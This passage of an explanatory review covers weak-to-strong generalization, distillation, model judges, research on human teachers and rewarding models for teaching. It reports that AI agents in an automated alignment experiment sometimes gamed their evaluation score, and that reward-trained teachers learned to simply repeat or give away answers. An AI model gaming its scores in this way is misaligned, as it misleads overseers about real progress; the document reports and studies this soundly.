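For example, suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. If the models were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

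Goel and colleagues paired each of four teachers of one to three billion parameters with each of three students of seven to nine billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their answers had been less similar to the teacher's before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Some of this was due to differences in accuracy, because students can learn more from a teacher that is further ahead. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

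The teachers in this experiment were smaller than the students but initially better at the tasks. They had already trained on them and averaged 79.2%, while the untrained students averaged 75.1%. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students to 82.5%, and training on correct labels raised them to 86.3%.

To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but the same student could answer after training on correct labels. Students trained by the weak teacher got 71.9% of these right, so they must have been using their own knowledge. They also got 42.2% of the questions that only the teacher had answered correctly, and the researchers conclude that the teacher passed on knowledge the student lacked. Part of that 42.2% may be luck, since two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

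On-policy distillation, by contrast, works better when teacher and student are close. The results probably differ because the teacher in Goel and colleagues' experiment only classified each question, so an unfamiliar style of writing or reasoning couldn't hinder the student.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes are also a problem when the teacher is a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly, without giving the judges the right answers. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

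In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The bias wasn't limited to models from the judge's own family. A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it accepts mistakes it would have made itself.

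A developer choosing a judge may therefore face a trade-off. Malik and colleagues advise building a reward model from the same model family as the student, because reinforcement learning then tends to work better. But a judge that shares the student's mistaken beliefs, for example about medicines, would reward the student for repeating them.

Finding a judge with different blind spots may also be getting harder. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, a panel of leading models will be less useful as a check on any one of them. All of these results are correlations, because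 the researchers could not make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

### Unfamiliar data and misleading cues

Weak teachers become less reliable when they label a kind of data they didn't train on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found that students did worse than their teachers on many kinds of corrupted photograph. It also trained 20 weak teachers that differed only in their random starting points. Their accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the choice of teacher mattered more there.

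The paper's solution, called RAVEN, lets the student learn how much weight to give each teacher. The student trains first on examples where all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weights as it learns from the rest. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it saw no correct labels. This is consistent with Li and Cai's proof, which rules out only a method that always works. RAVEN seems most likely to fail when all the teachers share a mistake, because the student would learn that mistake in the first stage.

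A teacher may also rely on a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them and mislabel a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when the share of such exceptions differs between the teacher's training data and the data it labels for the student. They prove for a linear model that the student outperforms its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. As the shares move apart, the student's advantage shrinks and can disappear, and adding more labels cannot restore it.

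Their experiments used images, but a model teaching aligned behaviour could have the same problem. If most of the dangerous requests in its training data were rude, it might treat politeness as a sign of safety. Its labels would then be least accurate on data with many polite but dangerous requests. Liu, Dong and Lei partly corrected for misleading cues by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, which doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

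### When the student should ignore the teacher

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the student on its own answers when these were probably better than the teacher's. They trained a classifier to predict whether the student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, could answer a given question correctly. When the classifier was confident that it could, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the teacher's label, adjusted to agree better with the labels of similar questions. The table shows the accuracy of two teachers and their students on questions about science (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and common sense (CosmosQA). "Confidence term" is the method Burns and colleagues used.

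| Test | Teacher | Teacher's score | All labels | Confidence term | Selective | Student's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
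| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best in every row, but a better teacher helped more. On all three tests, a student trained on every label from Qwen-1.8B beat one taught by GPT-2 with the selective method. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the teacher, rewarding the student's confidence made it worse than its teacher, which shows the danger of trusting a student that doesn't know the answer. The classifier needs some questions with known answers, but it also worked when those came from a different subject, which would be useful if overseers could check only some kinds of question.

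### Harmlessness and the student's pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested weak teachers on a task closer to how a model behaves. Teachers with about a billion parameters labelled which of two answers was more harmless, or more helpful, and students learned to predict this from the labels. The researchers repeated the test using 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B as students.

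The earliest versions of the students failed to outperform their teachers. Later versions did, and then their scores levelled off. A student therefore needs to have learned something about harm before a weak teacher can draw it out. Yao and colleagues give a mathematical reason in a simplified model. A student that starts with random weights can't learn a hard concept from too few labels, even correct ones, but pretraining can bring it close enough to the concept for a weak teacher's labels to help.

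They also found that a student learned better from weak labels when a simple linear classifier could already detect the concept in the student's activations. For harmlessness in Pythia, how well the classifier could detect the concept explained about 90% of the variation in the students' results. But we should expect a strong link, because the weak teacher trained only a linear layer on top of the student's unchanged activations. The result may not hold for students whose other weights also change.

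Recognising the more harmless answer is also different from giving it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* comes closer to testing behaviour, because it used weak teachers' preferences to train a student's own answers. The teachers had half a billion parameters and the student had seven billion. The teachers had learned which answers people found more helpful, but then had to choose the more harmless answers for the student. A teacher that had learned to favour helpfulness might prefer detailed instructions for taking a double dose to a short warning against it. The paper reports that RAVEN, which combines several teachers, improved on the best alternative method by 33% in its preference tests. This supports combining teachers, but GPT-4o was the only judge of which answers were better.

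Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents worked on a similar problem, using chat data, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

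This is far better than the 10% that Burns and colleagues usually achieved on chat preferences, although the models and data were different. The agents could check their ideas on an evaluation server, and they sometimes gamed the score in ways Anthropic hadn't anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. An overseer who knew less than the student would also have no such server to show which methods worked.

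## What does research on human teachers show?

Research suggests that human teachers need to know their subject, but that knowing more about it soon helps less than knowing what students get wrong. The best performers don't reliably give the best advice, and help that suits a beginner can hold back someone more advanced. These studies measure skills in areas such as science, arithmetic and word games, not conduct. They also apply only partly to AI models, because models don't learn the way people do.

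### Knowing the subject

In *Those Who Understand*, Shulman (1986) argued that teachers need pedagogical content knowledge, which joins knowledge of a subject with knowledge of how to teach it. It includes the most useful examples and explanations for each topic, and an understanding of what students already believe about it. Shulman contrasted California's 1875 examination for elementary school teachers, which gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching, with a typical state list of teaching skills from the 1980s, which covered planning and classroom management but left out knowledge of the subject.

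In *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement*, Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005) tested whether the mathematical knowledge used in teaching improves pupils' results. They followed 1,190 first-grade and 1,773 third-grade pupils in 115 American schools for a year, and gave the pupils' teachers multiple-choice questions. Some questions covered mathematics that many adults know, and others covered mathematics that mainly teachers use, such as judging whether three unusual ways of multiplying 35 by 25 would work for any two whole numbers.

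Pupils gained about two and a quarter points more on a standard mathematics test for each additional standard deviation in their teacher's score, after the researchers allowed for family background and other factors. That is roughly half to two-thirds of a month of extra progress over the year. The teacher's score predicted these gains better than certification or years of experience did. A similar test of knowledge for teaching reading didn't significantly predict progress in mathematics, so the benefit probably didn't come from general teaching ability.

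Teachers' scores mattered mostly at the bottom of the range. In first grade, pupils of the lowest-scoring fifth of teachers gained nearly ten points less than pupils of the top tenth, but above that lowest fifth, a higher score made little systematic difference. In third grade, the main gap was between the weakest 30% of teachers and the rest. In distillation, the benefit of a stronger teacher also levels off, but probably for a different reason. Hill and colleagues suggest that most teachers know enough mathematics to teach first grade. In distillation, the limit may instead be that a small model can't reproduce what a large one does.

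The test couldn't separate knowledge of mathematics from knowledge of pupils. Hill and colleagues also wrote questions about how pupils think, but left them out because they worked poorly in trials.

### Predicting the wrong answer

*Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert, 2016) describes a study, first published in 2013, that did separate the two. The researchers gave 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers of middle-school physical science and to their 9,556 students. The teachers answered each question and predicted which wrong answer students would choose most often.

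One question was about the wax of a candle that had burned away. Only 17% of students knew it had turned into invisible gases, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. On 12 of the 20 questions, at least half of the students who were wrong chose the same wrong answer, which the researchers took as a sign of a strong misconception. Teachers answered 82.5% of these questions correctly but predicted the most common wrong answer only 42.7% of the time.

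The table shows how much students improved over the year, in standard deviations of their first test scores:

| What the teacher knew | Questions without a strong misconception | Questions with one |
|---|---|---|
| Not the right answer | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| The right answer | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| The right answer and the popular wrong one | – | 0.56 |

A teacher's knowledge of the right answer helped students a lot when they had no strong misconception. When they did have one, a teacher who knew only the right answer was hardly more useful than a teacher who didn't know it.

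Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, found a similar pattern among 2,749 biology students. They measured a misconception's strength as the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular one. When this share was 40%, predicting the wrong answer gave teachers no advantage. For the strongest misconceptions, students whose teachers could predict the most popular wrong answer were about 10 percentage points more likely to be right at the end of the year than students whose teachers knew only the right answer, and about 20 points more likely than students whose teachers didn't know the right answer.

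Neither study trained teachers to predict wrong answers, so the teachers who did this well may also have been better in other ways. Years of experience didn't explain the result in the physical science study. General talent is a less likely explanation because the benefit was specific to the topic. A teacher's knowledge of electrical circuits was only weakly related to how well students learned about chemical reactions.

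When the physical science teachers got a question wrong, they usually chose the students' most common wrong answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that such teachers confidently teach the misconception. AI judges have a similar weakness when they share a student's mistaken beliefs.

### The costs of expertise

People who know a subject well can misjudge what beginners find difficult, a problem called the expert blind spot. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee teachers how difficult students would find various algebra problems. Those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems.

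Students' results don't fit that view. For example, a student who can't solve $8x+10=50$ might still be able to work out how many hours someone worked to earn £50, at £8 an hour plus a £10 tip. The study measured the trainees' opinions, not their teaching, so it doesn't show that the more expert trainees would teach worse.

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) tested whether the best performers give the best advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played a game in which they had a minute to make words from a board of letters, then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played six rounds, and some received tips from a randomly chosen adviser after the first round. The advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than the others'. The researchers found much the same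 with darts.

The best players wrote more suggestions. People who received longer advice thought it had helped them more, but the number of suggestions was unrelated to how much they improved. The researchers suggest that skilled players leave out basics they no longer think about, explain themselves poorly or offer more tips than anyone can use.

These games were short, and the British Psychological Society notes that people might benefit from longer advice if they had more time to absorb it. The advisers also wrote their tips without seeing the other person play, so they couldn't fit their advice to that person's mistakes.

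### Fitting help to the learner

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a child can do with help but not yet alone. In 1976, Wood, Bruner and Ross described how a tutor can work within that zone. They watched a tutor help children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor handled the parts that were too hard for a child and left the rest to them. The researchers called this support "scaffolding". A good tutor removes it as the learner improves.

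Support can hinder learners who no longer need it. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and explanatory notes, but experts did better with the original text alone. The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect. They attribute it to the limits of working memory, since experts have to give some attention to notes they don't need.

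In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 experiments on this effect, with 5,924 participants. According to The eLearning Coach, a website on course design, they found the effect in a wide variety of settings, though its size depended on the subject and the level of education. Helping novices made more difference than withholding help from experts. A teacher who doesn't know a student's level may therefore do less harm by explaining too much than too little.

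Individual tutoring lets a teacher fit the teaching most closely to the student. In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored student scored two standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class, or higher than about 98% of students in those classes. A 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn found a much smaller average advantage of human tutoring over no tutoring, 0.79 standard deviations. VanLehn suggested that Bloom's figure was so high partly because the tutored students had to meet a stricter standard before moving to the next unit.

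VanLehn also reviewed computer tutors. Programs that responded to each step of a student's work had an advantage of 0.76, almost the same as human tutors, while programs that responded only to the final answer had an advantage of 0.31. The difference between these programs resembles the difference between a teacher model that scores every token and one that gives a whole answer a single score. But the step-by-step programs also gave hints, so more frequent feedback may not explain all their advantage.

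### Choosing examples by what the learner will infer

A teacher who knows what a learner is likely to conclude can choose examples that rule out the wrong conclusions. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this choice mathematically. Let $h$ be the idea that the teacher wants to convey and $d$ the examples. Then

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha}$$

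The teacher is more likely to choose examples that would make the learner believe the right idea. The number $\alpha$ sets how strong this preference is. When $\alpha$ is zero, the teacher picks at random from the true examples, and when it is very high, the teacher always picks the most helpful ones. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1.

The learner knows that the teacher is choosing this way, and updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem:

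$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

where $P(h)$ is how likely the learner thought the idea was beforehand. Each equation depends on the other. To solve them, the researchers start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would believe, update the teacher's choices, and repeat until nothing changes.

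The paper works through a small game, which we can picture as three boxes in a row. The teacher has in mind a single box or an unbroken run of boxes, so there are six possibilities. The teacher shows the learner whether two of the boxes belong to the run. If the run is all three boxes, the first round of the calculation gives:

| Boxes shown as belonging | Runs that fit | Learner's belief in the right run | Chance that the teacher chooses this pair |
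|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1–2, 1–3 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 and 3 | 2–3, 1–3 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 and 3 | 1–3 | 100% | 50% |

All three pairs are true, but only the two ends settle the question.

The learner can also draw conclusions from what the teacher didn't choose. Suppose the teacher shows that box 1 belongs and box 3 doesn't. The run could be box 1 alone or boxes 1 and 2, and if the examples were random, these would be equally likely. But a teacher thinking of box 1 alone would choose this pair of examples only 20% of the time, because two other pairs are better. A teacher thinking of boxes 1 and 2 has no better pair, and would choose this one a third of the time. The learner should therefore give boxes 1 and 2 a probability of 62.5%. With further rounds of the same reasoning, this probability approaches 100%.

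Shafto and colleagues tested the theory in a rectangle game with 73 university students. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers and marked points inside or outside a given rectangle to help someone guess where it was. After the researchers adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge, as the theory predicts.

When students believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle, they tended to draw the rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. The researchers had generated the points attributed to the teacher, so the result shows that people expect teachers to choose helpful examples, but not how much people learn from a real teacher's choices.

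*Pedagogical learning* (2017) applies the idea to machines. Its participants taught regular expressions, which are patterns used to search text, by giving strings that match and strings that don't. Their examples came in clusters, whereas many learning algorithms assume independent random examples. For example, a teacher might follow a matching string with a nearly identical one that doesn't match, to show which character matters. As a proof of concept, the researchers modified an existing algorithm to expect this kind of teaching.

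Ordinary distillation makes no such assumption. Well-chosen examples can still help a student model, but the training makes no use of the fact that someone chose them.

### Whom learners believe

A learner who expects to be taught can draw the wrong lesson. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment with ten-month-old babies, in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in full view, hid it under another. The babies often kept searching under the first container. They made this mistake less often when the adult hid the toy without calling their name or making eye contact. The babies may have taken these signals as a sign that the adult was teaching them where the toy belonged.

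Children learn early to judge their teachers. Koenig, Clément and Harris reported in 2004 that three- and four-year-olds preferred to learn new words from someone who had named familiar objects correctly. Adults also consider whether a person's confidence is justified. In a 2007 experiment by Tenney and colleagues, people at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. But after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake, they put more trust in the one who had been unsure about the mistaken detail.

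Without such evidence, people rely on weaker signs. In the word-game experiments by Levari and colleagues, people strongly preferred advice from the top performers. Those who received advice did not know the adviser's score and seem to have judged the advice by its length.

### How far the comparison with models goes

The research on misconceptions is more relevant to a teacher model that writes examples in advance than to one used in on-policy distillation. The science teachers had to predict students' mistakes, while a teacher model in on-policy distillation is given the student's answers and only has to recognise the mistakes in them. If a student model tends to assume that a double dose makes up for a missed blood-pressure tablet, examples that explain why it doesn't should help more than examples that only give the correct instructions.

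A model's mistakes may differ from people's, so a list of common human misconceptions could be a poor guide to them. A developer can identify the student model's mistakes more directly by asking it each question many times and counting the wrong answers. Few schoolteachers could do this, and a class would remember the question from earlier attempts.

Motivation matters much less for a model than for a human student, because training on an example changes the model's weights however dull the example is. In the physical science study, students who did badly on a few simple reading and mathematics questions made no significant progress on questions with strong misconceptions, whatever their teacher knew. Sadler and Sonnert say that some of these students may not have been trying.

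Unnecessary lessons can harm a model. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that training on another model's solutions often made student models worse at mathematics they had already learned. The result looks like expertise reversal, but unnecessary notes only distract a human expert, whereas the extra training changed the student models' weights.

The comparison between human and model teachers is weakest for conduct. A person can learn arithmetic from a teacher without picking up the teacher's attitude to risk, but a model student may not be able to, as Tang and Yen's experiment with science answers showed. The studies of human teachers measured only whether students learned the subject, so their results would not reveal this problem.

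A person who catches a teacher in a confident mistake can also trust that teacher less afterwards. But standard distillation gives the teacher's next answer the same weight as before unless the developer intervenes.

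## Can a model be trained to teach?

Researchers can train a model to teach by rewarding it for its student's progress instead of for its own answers. A seven-billion-parameter teacher trained this way has produced better students in mathematics and science than a teacher almost a hundred times its size. The reward needs careful design because the easiest way to raise a student's score is often to give away the answer. All of these experiments trained teachers to improve their students' skills rather than their conduct.

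### Advice on a budget

The earliest experiments used reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn a task by trial and error. An agent that has mastered a game can suggest moves to a beginner. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied how a teacher should use a limited number of suggestions. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game.

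The simplest teacher spent all its advice on the student's first 1,000 moves. Another saved its advice for positions where the choice of move mattered most. Torrey and Taylor defined the importance of a position $s$ as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the teacher expects after move $a$. If the best move should bring 500 more points and the worst 100, the importance is 400. If every move leads to about the same score, the importance is near zero and the teacher saves its advice.

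Students learned faster still when they announced each move in advance and the teacher stepped in only to correct important mistakes. Most students can't announce their moves, so Torrey and Taylor also trained teachers to predict a student's next move from its earlier play. When both agents perceived the game the same way, these predictions were right at least about 80% of the time, and advice that used them helped more than advice based on importance alone.

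A weak player could teach a stronger one. Agents with a crude description of the game reached about 2,600 points on their own, and agents with a better description reached about 3,800. The weaker agents helped the stronger ones learn faster, but only when they aimed their advice at mistakes, and the students then overtook their teachers.

### Is the best player the best adviser?

Torrey and Taylor always chose the best player of each type as the teacher, so they didn't test whether the best players give the best advice. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this with six Pac-Man players that differed mainly in how much they weighted later rewards. Each player advised beginners on every fourth move.

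The best player averaged 3,634 points, while the two most helpful teachers averaged only 2,608 and 2,493. The player that averaged 2,493 was the worst of all six, but it improved every type of student. A slightly better player made a student with the same settings as its own significantly worse.

The two most helpful teachers also had the steadiest scores, with a standard deviation of 28% of the average, compared with 33% to 48% for the others. Fachantidis and colleagues then trained 30 more teachers with identical settings. Teachers with steadier scores again tended to have better students, but the correlation was only about 0.3 in size. The correlation with the teacher's own average score was about as large and just missed statistical significance, so neither measure strongly predicts how well a teacher's students will do.

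A good player may give a beginner bad advice because the player's best move is best only if the beginner continues as the player would. The first move of a long plan can be useless, or even dangerous, to a beginner that doesn't know the rest.

Fachantidis and colleagues also designed a way to train the teacher. For each suggestion, the teacher earns a reward equal to the difference in expected score between the suggested move and the one the student would otherwise make. It earns nothing for staying silent, so it learns to save its advice for moments when the student's own move would score much lower.

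### Teachers that see more than their students

Robotics researchers often train a student with a teacher that has extra information. In a simulated flight, for example, the teacher might receive the exact position of every obstacle, while the student has only a forward-facing camera. The teacher may swerve around a pillar that the camera doesn't show, and the student can't learn from its images when to do the same.

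Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, found that this can make an almost perfect teacher nearly useless. Their drone teachers avoided obstacles in more than 98% of flights, but students that copied them by two standard methods succeeded in only 5% and 8%. The researchers' remedy was to train teacher and student together and penalise the teacher for actions the student couldn't predict:

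$$J(\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

Here $r$ is the teacher's ordinary reward for the task, and the KL divergence is large wherever the student would probably act differently.

The effect is clearest in a maze where the teacher could see a safe path through a field of lava, but the student could not tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, and its students failed to follow. The penalised teacher gave up some of its reward to walk around the whole maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

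The drone teacher similarly learned to point its camera in the direction of flight. Its students succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 38% for the same method without the penalty. That difference is uncertain because it comes from three training runs whose results varied widely. Most of the improvement over the standard methods must have come from other parts of the method, such as the layers that the teacher and student shared.

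The penalty made more difference when a robot arm learned to open a drawer. All the teachers succeeded every time, and the penalty raised the students' success rate from 61% to 88%. The paper's text gives 77% rather than 88%, which matches its result for a slightly stronger penalty.

### Fitting explanations to the student

Language models can both demonstrate and explain their answers. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested whether prompting alone could get a teacher model to fit its explanations to a weaker student. The student received the explanations, but its weights didn't change.

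The researchers gave the teacher a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. For each new question, the teacher then predicted how much an explanation would raise the student's confidence in the correct answer. On questions that required combining several facts, the student scored 58% alone, 63% when the teacher explained every question, and 71% when the teacher explained only the 40% of questions where it expected to help most.

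However, the teacher used the correct answers to make those predictions. When it had to rely on its own answers, explaining the most promising 20% of questions worked about as well as explaining all of them, which saves effort but doesn't improve on the 63%.

Saha and colleagues also showed the teacher examples of explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes, so that it could write similar ones. This raised the best score by less than two points. With larger models the gain was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Knowing when to explain helped more than tailoring the explanation, at least for 2023 models.

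### Rewarding a teacher for what the student understands

Developers usually train reasoning models to solve problems, even when they will use those models only to write examples for other models. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI instead trained a model directly to teach. They gave a seven-billion-parameter teacher the question and the correct solution, and asked it to write an explanation connecting them. They then gave the question and explanation to a student model and measured the probability the student assigned to the solution.

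The teacher's reward for an explanation $e$ of question $q$ with solution $s$ was approximately

$$r=\overline{\log p_{\text{student}}(s\mid q,e)}-\lambda\,\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid q,s)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(e\mid q)\big)}$$

where the bars show averages over tokens and $\lambda$ was 3. The full version gives a little extra weight to the worst token in each part, so that a long explanation can't hide one baffling step. The first part rewards explanations that lead the student to the solution. The second penalises steps that would seem unlikely to a student that has read only the question and the explanation so far.

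As an invented example, suppose one explanation copies out the solution. The student can then predict the solution easily, with an average log-probability of −0.05, but the sudden appearance of the answer gives a divergence of 0.4. With a penalty of three times the divergence, the reward is −0.05 − 1.2, or −1.25. A step-by-step explanation with a log-probability of −0.30 and a divergence of 0.1 gets a reward of −0.60, so training favours it. Without the penalty, the copied solution would get the higher reward.

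This happened when Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty. The teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students averaged 34.1% on three mathematics and science tests, down from 39.2% before training.

With the full reward, the teacher wrote explanations for about 17,000 problems, and the researchers trained students on them. The table compares these students with others that learned from edited solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters:

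| Student | Problems | Before training | DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | Trained 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's lead is clearest with 1,000 problems. With 17,000 the lead is small, given that one more correct answer on the shortest test adds 1.1 points to the average. The small teacher also benefited from DeepSeek-R1, the model it was compared with, because the researchers briefly trained it on R1's reasoning before they began rewarding it for teaching.

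A fairer test of the new reward compares the trained teacher with a model of the same size that was trained to solve problems instead. Students that started from the teacher's explanations and then practised solving problems with reinforcement learning finished at 50.5%, compared with 38.6% for those that started from the problem-solver's solutions. Editing those solutions with another model raised the second figure to 43.9%. The teacher had access to the correct solutions, while the problem-solver had to find its own, which may explain some of the difference.

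The teacher seems to have had much of the skill before reinforcement learning. Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem before that training, then ranked them by the reward. Students trained on the top-ranked explanations gained 90% as much as DeepSeek-R1's students. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by scoring a teacher's explanations with the student and keeping the best.

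### Practice in continuing the student's work

In on-policy distillation, the teacher judges text the student has begun, which may be very unlike its own. The Pac-Man adviser had the same problem, since its suggestions suited only its own plans. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) describes training the teacher before distillation to continue the student's unfinished reasoning, with a reward for reaching the correct final answer.

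*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses a similar method and notes that the teacher is free to correct or abandon a mistaken line of reasoning. It also acknowledges that the reward depends only on the final answer, while the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to each token. A teacher could therefore get better at producing final answers without its token probabilities becoming reliable.

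### Critics that learn from the revision

Developers can judge a critic, a teacher that comments on the student's answer, by how well the student then revises that answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the student revises a computer program after reading the criticism, and the critic's reward depends on whether the new program works. For tasks where answers can't be tested this way, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards criticism that leads to revisions that judges prefer. Neither method requires anyone to assess the criticism itself, but estimating its usefulness reliably takes many revisions and judgements.

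*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that training a critic can be more efficient than training the student. A single answer that a student revised with the critic's help was right more often than the majority vote of 12 answers from a student trained directly. But the student that used the critic kept the same weights, so it would need the critic for every new question.

A student might improve its answer even if the criticism was poor, and it might be unable to carry out sound criticism. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore scores the first answer, the criticism and the revision together. It also trains the student on successful revisions, and it keeps retraining the critic because advice that suited the student at the start may be too easy for it later.

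### Following the student's own steps

The form of the criticism matters as well as its content. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems in three ways. One student received only a reward for correct answers. The other two learned by self-distillation, in which a copy of the student with extra help in its prompt acts as the teacher. The help was either a complete reference solution or criticism by a 32-billion-parameter model, which copied out the student's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each test problem:

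| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 19.7 | 26.7 |
| Reference solution | 30.6 | 43.3 |
| Step-by-step criticism | 35.8 | 56.7 |

As in other on-policy distillation, training discourages a token when the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does. Here, that difference comes mainly from the help in the teacher's prompt. Suppose a student answers the question about the missed tablet with "These tablets work for many hours. You should take both." A reference answer might begin by suggesting a call to the pharmacist. With that answer in its prompt, the teacher will give a lower probability even to the student's first sentence, which is true, and training will discourage it. If the prompt instead contains criticism that repeats the first sentence and corrects only the second, training will target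 the mistake.

In the examples Kara and Ersoy examined, the reference solution lowered the probability of tokens throughout a completely correct answer simply because the answer was worded differently. Step-by-step criticism supported the correct steps and sharply discouraged the tokens around an error. The critic had to copy out the correct steps in full, because with a comment such as "This step is correct", the teacher could drift towards other wording. Gensyn, the researchers' company, says that in the usual failure the student copies the style of the assisted answer instead of its reasoning.

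The experiment was small, with 282 training problems and 30 test problems, and the researchers reported each method's best result from any point in training. Their evidence about style comes from a handful of examples. The advantage also depends on the student being partly right. When the student's whole approach was wrong, the critic wrote a new solution, and the training signal looked much like the one from a reference solution.

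### When giving away the answer pays

Human tutors often hold back an answer so that the student has to work it out. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) explains why a model rewarded for its student's success may instead learn to give the answer away. An earlier method tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in the student's context, so the tutor's surest way to earn the reward was to state the answer.

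Macina and colleagues changed the test in two ways. The student had to solve a new problem of the same kind, and the researchers hid everything the tutor had written, leaving only the student's own side of the conversation. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the student's chances of solving the new problem without and with its notes, the reward for an improvement is based on

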